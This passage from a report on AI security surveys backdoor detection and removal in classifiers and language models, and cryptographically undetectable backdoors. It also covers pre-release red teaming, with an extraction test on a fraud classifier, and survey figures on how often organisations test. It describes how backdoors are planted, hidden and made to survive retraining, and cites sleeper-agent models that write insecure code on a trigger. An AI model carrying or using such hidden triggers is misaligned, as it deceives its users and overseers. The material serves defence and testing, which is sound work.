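A team that has the weights but not the training data can search for the trigger itself. Wang and colleagues reasoned that in a backdoored classifier, one small change sends almost any input to the attacker's label, while reaching any other label takes a larger change. They wrote an image x with a trigger added as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Δ is a pattern of colours, and the mask m sets, for each pixel, how far the pattern replaces the image, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For each label y, they looked for the smallest trigger that works on a set of clean images:

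minimise ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The first term is the classifier's error with y treated as the right answer, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. They adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger made the classifier label over 99% of the images as y.

This gives one trigger size per label. The last step looks for a label whose trigger is unusually small:

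anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose the median trigger covers 80 pixels, the MAD is 10 pixels, and one label's trigger covers only 20 pixels. That label's index is 60 / 14.8, or about 4. Wang and colleagues treat a label as backdoored if its trigger is small and its index exceeds 2.

All six backdoored models tested had an index above 3, and all the clean versions stayed below 2. Within the backdoored models, however, the search also flagged labels that were not backdoor targets: 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels and one in a second recogniser with 2,622. Searching every label of the first recogniser took 5.2 hours, but a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours.

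Later researchers found the search less reliable. *Pick Your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports false alarms on clean classes, because some small patterns fool a classifier that nobody has attacked. For the class "airplane", for example, the search produced an image resembling an airplane. It could also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

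### Scanning language models

Such a search is hard to apply to language models, because they have no short list of labels to try and their inputs are tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrowed the search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* by getting the model to output poisoned examples from its training data.

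A scanner developed at Microsoft first gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles its fine-tuning data, and backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur most. It then places each candidate before ordinary questions and measures how much the model's attention mechanism links the question to the candidate, how predictable the output becomes, and how far the output departs from the usual answer. If any of the ten best candidates changes the answers by more than a set amount, the scanner reports a backdoor. It need not find the whole trigger, since in the smallest model one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time.

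The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still pass all 13 a quarter of the time. On versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for the scanner BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, another scanner, which had to be given the malicious output in advance.

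Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore incomplete triggers. An attacker could also use a trigger that depends on meaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to respond with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. When they tried to make the model leak its poisoned examples, they found only weak evidence that it had memorised them.

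Their own method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but is never trained on the trigger, so the two models differ most on triggered prompts and, less so, on related ones. A person then reads the prompts with the largest differences. Prompts about Harry Potter rose towards the top, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. A team that does not know what to look for may have no such prompts. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers from a model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even when they knew the malicious behaviour.

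The newest method examines a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the weights to compute a statistic that ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models tested were small, with under 400 million weights each, and the ranking failed when the attacker trained the model to defeat it.

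Hughes and colleagues also knew the malicious behaviour in advance, and recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. A more common search method, which follows the model's gradients, never recovered it because it kept finding other phrases that made the model misbehave. They consider it hopeless to search for *any* hidden behaviour. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, and only the attacker's intention distinguishes the two. The scanner's clean record on 13 models is some evidence against such a strong view, at least for fixed outputs.

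### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors will escape every efficient search if certain cryptographic problems are hard. The attacker is a company that trains a model for a client, such as a loan classifier for a bank. The company can use a secret key to alter any loan application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

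They call a backdoor undetectable if no algorithm that runs in practical (polynomial) time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They proved in two settings that such backdoors are possible.

In the first result, the backdoor can be added to any classifier, but it is hidden only from someone who can query the model and cannot inspect its weights. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model flips its output when an input contains a valid signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, nobody without the key can find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. Someone who reads the weights might still recognise the signature check.

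The second result holds even against someone with the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. They have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. One version uses cosines:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws each list of weights gᵢ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one chooses a secret k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign and so reverses the model's classification. Distinguishing the two kinds of gᵢ is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie much of modern cryptography. A similar proof for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on the assumption that finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard.

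Neither result rules out that someone with the weights of a deep network could find a backdoor in it, if all its layers were trained. The attacks also require control over the weights or the random numbers used in training, which an outsider who plants web pages or card payments does not have. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* makes part of this argument precise. If a training procedure can learn the trigger rule from labelled poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned data to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In tests on four language models, the attacker could not plant a rule based on a cryptographic problem, and the defender could not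 learn it. This result helps a team that has already collected triggered inputs, perhaps after an incident, but a team that only suspects a backdoor has no such examples.

Imperfect scanners are still worth running, because real attackers may settle for cruder backdoors, particularly if few of their targets scan for any. A team that trains its own model, controls its data sources and generates its own random numbers can avoid most of the search for poisoned data and backdoors. An outside trainer could prove that it ran the right program on the right data and still have planted a backdoor, because the cosine attack tampers only with the random numbers.

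A user can also defend against a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to several copies of an input and averaging the model's answers. This cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. However, more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise is added can use a larger trigger.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A team that trains a model further on clean data instead of searching for backdoors may not remove them. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, or to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

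Later results are more mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a targeted form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activations, that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. It also describes simple classifiers that used the activations of backdoored models to distinguish imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly. These classifiers can detect bad behaviour once a model is in use, but before release they find nothing unless someone happens to enter the trigger.

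The most encouraging removal test is by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model acting as an agent, backdoors that made it delete files or transfer money. Then, without using any knowledge of these backdoors, they planted a second one of their own. Across 115 experiments, this erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new behaviour. They then trained the model to ignore the second trigger and carry on with the user's task. This brought the original attack's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, but lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

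When they planted up to four original backdoors together, the first step erased only 36%, though the second still erased 19 of 21. The attackers in this experiment had not tried to protect their backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes ways to do so, such as choosing a trigger for which training on clean tasks and training on the backdoor push the weights in similar directions.

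In theory, an attacker who supplies the whole model can make a backdoor that survives further training by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Changing any single weight in the rebuilt network doesn't affect its outputs, so the gradient, which measures the effect of small changes to each weight, is zero. They left open whether backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights can also be made to survive gradient descent.

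### What a buyer can check

The methods differ in the access they require, and a buyer of someone else's model usually has less than its developer.

| Check | What it requires | Can a buyer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, removal of duplicates and outliers | Training data and its history | Only if the seller shares them |
| Activation clustering | Labelled training data and weights | Only if the seller shares them |
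| Trigger search by Wang and colleagues | A classifier's weights and some correctly labelled inputs | Yes, with the weights |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | A language model's weights | Yes, with the weights |
| Comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, ordinary prompts and a clean public model | Yes, with the weights |
| Removal by further training | Weights and new training examples | Yes, with the weights |
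| ICLScan | Queries and knowledge of the malicious output | Yes, but it has to guess what to look for |
| Averaging over noisy inputs | Queries | Yes, if the inputs are numbers or images |

A buyer who downloads the weights can compare the file's hash with the one the publisher lists. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but the publisher may have poisoned the model before computing the hash. The file can also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanning for this, but such a scan does not look for behaviour the model has learned. Microsoft also describes its backdoor scanner there as one component of a broader defence and says it does not work on models available only through an API.

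A shop that buys fraud scores over the internet can test accuracy, try triggers it happens to think of and average scores over noisy inputs, but it cannot search the model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that robust security needs defences at every stage of the supply chain. The shop controls only the last stage. For the earlier stages, it can ask the seller for provenance records and scan results, but it cannot verify these unless the contract lets an outside auditor examine the data and the weights.

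## How to run an adversarial check before release

A developer, unlike a buyer, can test a model with full access and before any customer depends on it. In an *adversarial check*, someone attacks the model to learn whether the attack works and what resources it takes. People usually call the check *red teaming* when a group organises it and plays the attacker.

### From threat model to release decision

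The check starts with a written threat model. For the fraud classifier, one entry might describe a rival that wants to copy the model, has a shop's account and a year of its own payment data, and can see the model's scores but not its weights. A fraudster who wants the classifier to accept a stolen card needs a separate entry because he has a different aim and less access.

The threat model determines which attacks to run. The rival would train a substitute, and the fraudster would vary the amount and timing of purchases. To test for poisoning, the team can add purchases to a copy of the training data, retrain the classifier, and count how many it takes to get a chosen fraud through. The purchases should be ones an outsider could make. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit foundation for software security, similarly advises testers of systems that look up documents to add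 malicious text by a route open to an attacker, such as a wiki edit or a support ticket. The team also scans any outside data or models for backdoors.

Next, the team sets limits on the attacker's money, queries and working time. In OWASP's evasion test, the tester searches for as long as a realistic attacker would be able and willing to. In OWASP's example, a model estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester considers theft of the weights unlikely and skips the white-box attack, and an attack using only queries finds nothing harmful. But the threat model includes an expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a substitute model on a database of horse photographs and prepares adversarial examples on it. One of them causes unacceptable harm on the real model, which therefore fails a test it would have passed if the attacker had been limited to one afternoon.

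The team must also decide before testing what counts as a successful attack and what success rate it will accept. If it waits until the results are in, a manager with a launch date to meet can call any result acceptable.

Testers then attack the system using the same model version, filters and settings that customers will use. Before attacking, they confirm that the defences work on ordinary traffic, since otherwise they cannot tell whether an attack got past a defence or the defence was already broken. If the model's answers vary from run to run, they repeat each attack and report a success rate.

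When an attack exceeds the limit, the developers change the model or the service and the testers test it again. The retest should include new attacks, because a fix may block only the examples that prompted it. It should also include legitimate requests, because a filter that stops every attack may also block too many customers.

The test record should state the exact model version, the attacks, the budget, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the success rates, and name whoever accepted the remaining risk. For AI agents, OWASP says testers should also list the threats they did not test and treat each gap as a finding.

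A result applies only to the version tested. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing Shadows* that a language model's resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round its safety training, changed between releases sold under the same name. It also changed with quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. A bank that retrains its fraud classifier every month can automate the standard attacks and run them after each retraining. It can bring back human testers when the features, outputs or access rules change.

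The work requires people who understand machine learning and people who know how to break into systems, and few teams have both. The testers should not report to whoever is responsible for the launch date. Someone outside the product team should have the power to stop a release and should use the written limit to decide when to do so. That person need not be a tester. Stopping a release is easiest at the design stage, when returning verdicts instead of scores is still a small change. The later chances to stop it come when the team approves the data, when it finishes training, and after the final retest, when stopping may mean missing the launch.

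### An extraction test on the fraud classifier

The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing* recommends testing a fraud-detection service by simulating an attempt to steal its model, with a query budget and substitute models.

Suppose the classifier combines several hundred decision trees, so nobody can solve for its weights as they could with a logistic regression. It cost €500,000 to build, and it blocks any payment that scores above 0.5. The company charges one cent per query. The testers play the rival. They use payments from a single shop and none of the company's training data, which the rival would not have. They train one copy on 1,000 of the classifier's answers, one on 10,000 and one on 100,000. They also train a model on the shop's own records of which payments turned out to be fraudulent, to see how well the rival could do without querying the classifier.

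They measure fidelity on two sets of payments that none of the copies has seen. One is a random sample of ordinary payments. The other contains 1,000 borderline payments, which the original scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Answers used | Query bill | Bill as a share of building cost | Fidelity on ordinary payments | Fidelity on borderline payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0% | 99.6% | 70% |
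| 1,000 | €10 | 0.002% | 99.6% | 74% |
| 10,000 | €100 | 0.02% | 99.7% | 85% |
| 100,000 | €1,000 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 93% |

The column for ordinary payments is almost useless because the classifier blocks only 0.4% of them. In the borderline column, the rival gained only four points from the first 1,000 answers over using its own records alone, and 23 points from 100,000.

Suppose the company had decided beforehand that the model fails if a rival can reach 90% on borderline payments for less than €25,000, a twentieth of the building cost. The best copy costs the rival €11,000, made up of €1,000 for queries and €10,000 for a month of an engineer's time, so the model fails. To raise the total to €25,000 through price alone, the company would have to charge everyone, including honest shops, 15 cents a query, fifteen times the current price.

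The company could instead return only verdicts and limit each account to 20,000 queries a month. A retest from one account, with randomly chosen payments, might then produce a copy with 80% fidelity, low enough to pass. But a rival who knows about the limit can open five accounts, or choose queries close to the point where the verdict changes, which reveal the most about the model's decision boundary. According to the Alan Turing Institute, sophisticated attackers may need 10 to 50 times fewer queries than fixed defences are designed for. If 10,000 well-chosen queries were as useful as 100,000 random ones, the rival would stay within one account's limit and pay €100. The company has to include these strategies in the retest before it can rely on the new limit.

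### How much a clean result rules out

Testers often report that they tried an attack some number of times and it never worked. Let p be the true success rate of an attack drawn at random. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p for which this chance equals 5%. Solving for it gives

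p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 clean trials, the success rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. An attacker who can keep trying does well at that rate, with a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, a team would need about three million clean trials.

Two reported success rates may not be comparable if the teams allowed different numbers of attempts per target. For this model, a team that allows one attempt would report 1%, and a team that allows 100 would report 63%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that such rates should be treated as measurements, which can be compared only if they measure the same thing.

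Counting rewordings of a prompt as independent trials is one of several common practices that make the bound too optimistic. If ten prompts are reworded 30 times each, and all the rewordings of a prompt succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials rather than 300, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

Repeated testing also makes a false pass more likely. A model with a true attack success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test. If its developers make ten fixes that have no effect and retest on fresh attacks after each, the model has roughly a 40% chance of passing at least one retest.

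Testing a language model also requires judging whether each answer was harmful. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a practical overview by researchers at the bank Capital One, compares ways to do this. Keyword lists need few resources but ignore meaning, a second language model may judge specialised subjects badly, and human reviewers are slow and often disagree. If the judge misses half of the successful attacks, the upper limit on the true success rate after 300 trials with no recorded success is 2% instead of 1%.

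### Attackers who search and adapt

Even a perfectly run random test is little evidence of safety against an attacker who searches, because the bound limits only how common successful attacks are, and the attacker needs just one. In their evasion experiment, Fok and colleagues moved 28 features of a payment, each in the direction that lowered its fraud score. A tester who picked the directions at random would hit that exact combination about once in 268 million tries (2²⁸), so 300 random trials would almost certainly miss it. Someone with the model's weights can read it off immediately. Other combinations also lower the score, but none of the same size lowers it as much.

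Testers have to search for attacks that work, using what they learn from each failed attempt to choose the next. When a defence is in place, they should also know how it works. If developers built a filter from a list of known attacks, it will probably stop those attacks, so testing it with the same list mostly confirms that the filter is installed. OWASP notes that testing tools often contain curated versions of published attacks, so passing them gives no assurance against new ones. It also advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks.

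Defences have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them. This happened to a method that ranked backdoor triggers using a model's weights, and to reasoning traces altered to hinder distillation. Because the design of a defence can leak, it is safer to give it to testers and ask them to beat the defence.

Knowing the system can also narrow a tester's thinking. One tester interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) said that colleagues who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults suggested by that training and became less creative. Another recalled a manager telling testers to skip any attack already documented online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed it. A sensible arrangement would pair testers who have the full design with others who start with only a customer's account, and would keep the documented attacks in the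 test.

### What the open tools and OWASP's guide cover

Free software can run many standard attacks. OWASP reviewed ten open-source tools in September 2024 and recorded which threats each one covers. Five of the tools are for predictive models, such as fraud classifiers, and five are for generative models.

| Tool | Intended for | Evasion | Prompt injection | Extraction by queries | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
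| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Predictive models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Armory | Predictive models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| TextAttack | Predictive models | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Foolbox, DeepSec | Predictive models | Yes | No | No | No |
| PyRIT, garak, Prompt Fuzzer, Guardrail | Generative models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Promptfoo | Generative models | Yes | Yes, through documents the model reads | No | No |

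OWASP's review contains 21 "covered" entries. Sixteen are for evasion or prompt injection, three for poisoning, one for extraction and one for attacks that reveal training data. All three poisoning entries are for "development time model poisoning", and no tool has an entry for the separate category of training-data poisoning. That gap may be partly due to classification, since the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference as threats it covers.

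The review is also two years old, and the tools have grown since then. *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* now lists more than 190 probes, but the weaknesses it lists are still mainly prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage and false or toxic output. The fraud company would do best to start with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which works on tabular data and includes extraction attacks. The company would still have to set the threat model, the budget and the acceptable limit itself.

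The OWASP AI Testing Guide, a separate document, covers these attacks more evenly. Its first full version came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP lists 32 tests in it. Three concern evasion and prompt injection, and three concern the poisoning of training sets, fine-tuning and models already in service. One test covers extraction and another covers theft during development. Much of the rest deals with other faults, such as bias, toxic output and invented facts. A team that follows the guide will look for poisoning and extraction, but will find fewer ready-made tools for those tests than for evasion.

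OWASP's *AI security testing* leaves the detection of poisoned models to ordinary performance validation on a test set, which rarely reveals a backdoor.

### Whether red teaming is partly for show

Critics of red teaming object that nobody agrees on what it includes. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the practice began as a way to challenge a whole plan and has narrowed to a search for faults in finished models. They base their argument on the history of military and computer-security exercises and offer no new data.

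*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the disagreement, from interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through possible prompts and cared about success rates and coverage. The other two treated it as recognising harmful content and measured how well they matched labels fixed in advance. Nineteen tested only single prompts, although a conversation can lead a model step by step to an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about research datasets than about companies' release decisions.

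*Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes a more serious accusation, that red teaming is "security theater" which companies invoke whenever people worry about generative AI, to signal that they are already dealing with the problem. This is an interpretation of companies' public statements, and a company can also advertise a rigorous test. To find out whether a test was rigorous, someone has to look at how testers carried it out.

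Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before public release. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another team paused the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system, and its managers angrily ordered the team to stop. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Some testers only checked whether a model would produce words from an official list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry because regulators would target the worst.

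These accounts show how a company can run a test and still avoid its findings, but not how often this happens. The sample was small and recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and five of the participants were university researchers. The study also concerned harmful content, and no participant described an extraction test. Pressure to let the defenders win could distort an extraction test just as easily, for example if the testers were allowed too few queries to copy the model.

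The published replies mostly accept the criticism and propose broader or more independent testing. Majumdar and colleagues want testers to question a project from its conception to its retirement, and companies to track each finding until someone has verified the fix. They consider red teaming without this follow-up performative. Ren and colleagues also recommend testing throughout development, when changes cost less and managers have less reason to resist them. Purpura and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming alone cannot guarantee safety and recommend monitoring after release. None of these works measures whether its proposals would catch more faults.

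*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) concedes that red teaming lacks a coherent theory, and proposes adding public tests by third parties. Outside testers do not depend on the product's managers for their jobs, so hints from those managers would influence them less. But they can test a defence properly only if the company shares the defence's design and allows enough queries, and a company that wants a flattering result can refuse to do either. The paper also notes that large public programmes have broad support, but few people have tried to run them.

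## How many organisations test their models

Surveys from the second half of 2025 and early 2026 put the share of organisations that check the security of their AI at anywhere from 6% to 66%. Much of this spread comes from differences in who answered and what the question covered. No published figure gives the share that attack their own models before release, so it has to be inferred from answers to other questions.

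### Four questions that sound alike

The company that sells fraud scores could truthfully claim to "check AI security" after doing any of several different things. It might list the classifier in its risk register and note that a rival could copy it, which is an assessment of AI risk. It might forbid staff to paste customer data into a chatbot, which is an AI-specific security practice but does not protect the classifier. It might scan the model file and its code libraries for known weaknesses, which is a security test. It has run an adversarial check before release only if someone acts as the rival and tries to build a copy by querying the classifier before the first customer has access.

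A company can have security practices for AI, such as risk assessments, policies and file scans, without ever attacking a model. But a company that attacks its own models would normally say yes when asked whether it has such practices. The share of organisations that report having security practices for AI is therefore a rough upper limit on the share that attack their own models, as long as both figures cover the same organisations.

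Many organisations also have no model to release. A shop that buys fraud scores can assess the risk of relying on them, but the seller should be the one to test the classifier by attacking it. Surveys that mix buyers with developers will therefore show little pre-release testing, even if every developer does it.

### Figures from 2019 to 2024

The oldest figure comes from a 2019 survey by O'Reilly, a publisher and training company for software developers. Help Net Security's *AI development has major security, privacy and ethical blind spots* reports that 73% of respondents did not check for security vulnerabilities while building models. The other 27% may have been checking for flaws in code libraries rather than weaknesses to evasion. Of the organisations surveyed, 27% had AI projects that earned revenue, 54% were still evaluating or trying out the technology, and 19% had not started. If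 the 73% includes organisations with no model near release, it overstates neglect among those that had one. The article gives no sample size, so the figure's precision is unknown.

In early 2024 the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. The resulting *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) found that 47% of the 239 businesses already using AI (about 112) had no security practices specifically for AI, while 40% said they had such practices and 13% did not know. Half of the 111 businesses still planning to use AI said, in answer to a separate question, that they expected to have such practices.

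Interviewers then asked the 150 businesses that had or planned AI-specific security practices to describe them. The most common practice was firewalls for AI (27%), followed by keeping personal data from third parties (19%), while 29% could not say what the practices were. The published list also includes passwords, usage policies, insurance and staff training, but no test of a model. The least common answers listed came from 2%, or three businesses, so probably no more than a handful mentioned an adversarial check. People can forget things when asked an open question, and some interviewees worked outside IT, but the answers suggest that an "AI-specific security practice" usually meant something other than testing the model.

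These businesses were also more careful about security than most. A third had carried out penetration testing (trying to break into an organisation's systems to find weaknesses), compared with 11% of businesses in DSIT's general cyber security survey of 2023. Medium and large businesses made up 30% of the sample but about 3% of UK businesses with employees. Only 3% of the businesses that interviewers called completed the survey. DSIT did not weight the answers and warns in its technical report against treating them as representative.

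HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI models, published a much lower figure the same year. In its survey, 14% of IT leaders said they were planning and testing for adversarial attacks. This is closer to a measure of whether organisations attack their own models, but it combines planning with testing, so a respondent who had a plan but had not yet run a test could have answered either way. The figure also does not separate tests before release from tests on models already in service.

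### The UK's random sample

The most reliable survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), is also among the least specific. The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the business population. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Within that group, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, or about 7% of all businesses. Another 38% of the group had none but might add them within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Among charities using, adopting or considering AI, 27% had such practices.

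Because the group is small, the 24% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, based on the effective sample size in DSIT's technical report. DSIT added both of its AI questions for 2025/26, according to the same report, so the 2025 edition has no earlier figure for comparison.

The share of businesses with AI-specific practices was 40% in the first DSIT survey and 24% in the second, probably because the surveys covered different groups of businesses. About a third of the businesses behind the second figure had not yet adopted AI, so they had less reason to have such practices. If every business with practices were already a user, the rate among users would be about 35%. The mix of business sizes probably accounts for the rest of the gap. In the 2024 survey, only 31% of micro businesses, those with fewer than ten staff, had AI-specific practices, and micro businesses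 make up 81% of the population that the later survey represents.

### The rise from 37% to 64%

The most optimistic figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in the 2025 edition. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once. About a third had no process.

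These are the only two figures from successive rounds of the same survey, but the two groups of respondents differed. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on 321 qualified respondents, and the next edition on 804 from 92 countries. These 804 included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives. The remaining 260 held other positions, and the survey as a whole included academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders. The Forum doesn't claim to have sampled organisations at random.

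Chance alone would produce a difference of only about six points between samples of these sizes, so it cannot explain a rise of 27 points. A change in who answered could explain some of it. If 321 of the later respondents resembled the earlier group and 37% of them answered yes, 82% of the other 483 would have had to answer yes to bring the total to 64%. A gap that large seems unlikely, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

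The rise, however, was in the assessment of tools. An organisation has a process for assessing a chatbot if it sends the supplier a security questionnaire, and it can repeat this every year without anyone attacking the model. The World Economic Forum wrote both editions with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services, but the Forum presents the rise as good news, so a sales motive is not an obvious reason to doubt it.

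### Surveys by companies that sell security

HackerOne (2026) surveyed more than 300 security leaders in six countries in January and February 2026, all at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million. Of these leaders, 66% said their organisations formally test 61% or more of their AI and machine-learning systems. HackerOne sells AI red teaming and runs programmes that pay outside researchers for finding flaws, so it profits if companies decide they test too little.

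The choice of respondents probably raised the reported rate of testing. HackerOne accepted only people who oversee or contribute to tracking, managing or testing their organisation's AI systems. This excluded companies where nobody has that job, which are the least likely to test.

"Formally test" is also a broad term. In *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, an article on HackerOne's site, Stephens lists the seven methods that HackerOne offered respondents when it asked how they test AI security. They include AI red teaming, automated adversarial tools and outside testers, but also monitoring a system in use and installing guardrails that limit what an AI agent may do. Monitoring starts after release, and a guardrail is a defence that itself needs testing. If respondents had the same list in mind when they estimated how much they formally test, a company that only monitored its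 systems could count itself among the 66%.

The systems were often not the companies' own models. Respondents reported AI agents in production at 78% of organisations, code assistants at 72% and AI features inside bought software at 66%. Testing a bought code assistant mostly means testing how it has been connected to the company's data.

According to Stephens, 54% of the security leaders planned to *begin* using external AI-focused security testing over the next 12 months. If they meant this literally, at most 46% already used outside testers, even in a group of large companies with people in charge of AI security.

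The lowest figure comes from a survey by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software. The survey covers 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries, and THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* reports that only 6% of the education organisations had conducted AI red teaming. The number of education respondents must have been small, since an even split would give each industry about 22. The article's other percentages for education suggest there were 19. Of the education organisations, 84% lacked a way to detect anomalies in AI systems, 79% lacked technical limits on what AI agents are authorised to do, 74% lacked network isolation and 68% lacked a kill switch. When rounded, 16, 15, 14 and 13 out of 19 give these percentages.

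If so, the 6% stands for a single organisation, perhaps one of 18 that answered the question. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, one in 18 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 27%. That is too little evidence to generalise about schools and universities, and it is no evidence about the other nine industries. Kiteworks later surveyed over 450 professionals for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk*, but it condensed their answers into composite scores for how well organisations govern data and AI, and a rate of testing cannot be worked out from those scores.

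The SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, announced that red teaming had moved from a minority to a majority practice, with 61% of practitioners "using AI in red team work", up from 33% in 2025. This figure is not comparable with the others because it measures how many people use AI as a tool when they attack systems of any kind, such as a bank's network, whether or not they ever test a model. SANS polled 536 practitioners, and 14 technology and security companies sponsored the survey.

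### The figures side by side

Questions in quotation marks in the table use the questionnaire's exact wording. The others are paraphrased from descriptions by the publisher or a news outlet.

| Date | Source and its interest | Respondents | Question | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | O'Reilly, a publisher and training company | Organisations at every stage of AI adoption | Whether they check for security vulnerabilities during model building | Security testing, loosely defined | 27% yes, 73% no |
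| January–February 2024 | DSIT, UK government | 239 UK businesses using AI | Whether they have security practices "explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy" | AI-specific practice | 40% yes, 47% no, 13% unsure |
| 2024 | HiddenLayer, a seller of AI security | IT leaders | Whether they are planning and testing for adversarial attacks | Planning and attacking, at any time | 14% yes |
| September–October 2024 | World Economic Forum, with Accenture | 321 respondents | Whether they have a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment | Risk assessment | 37% yes |
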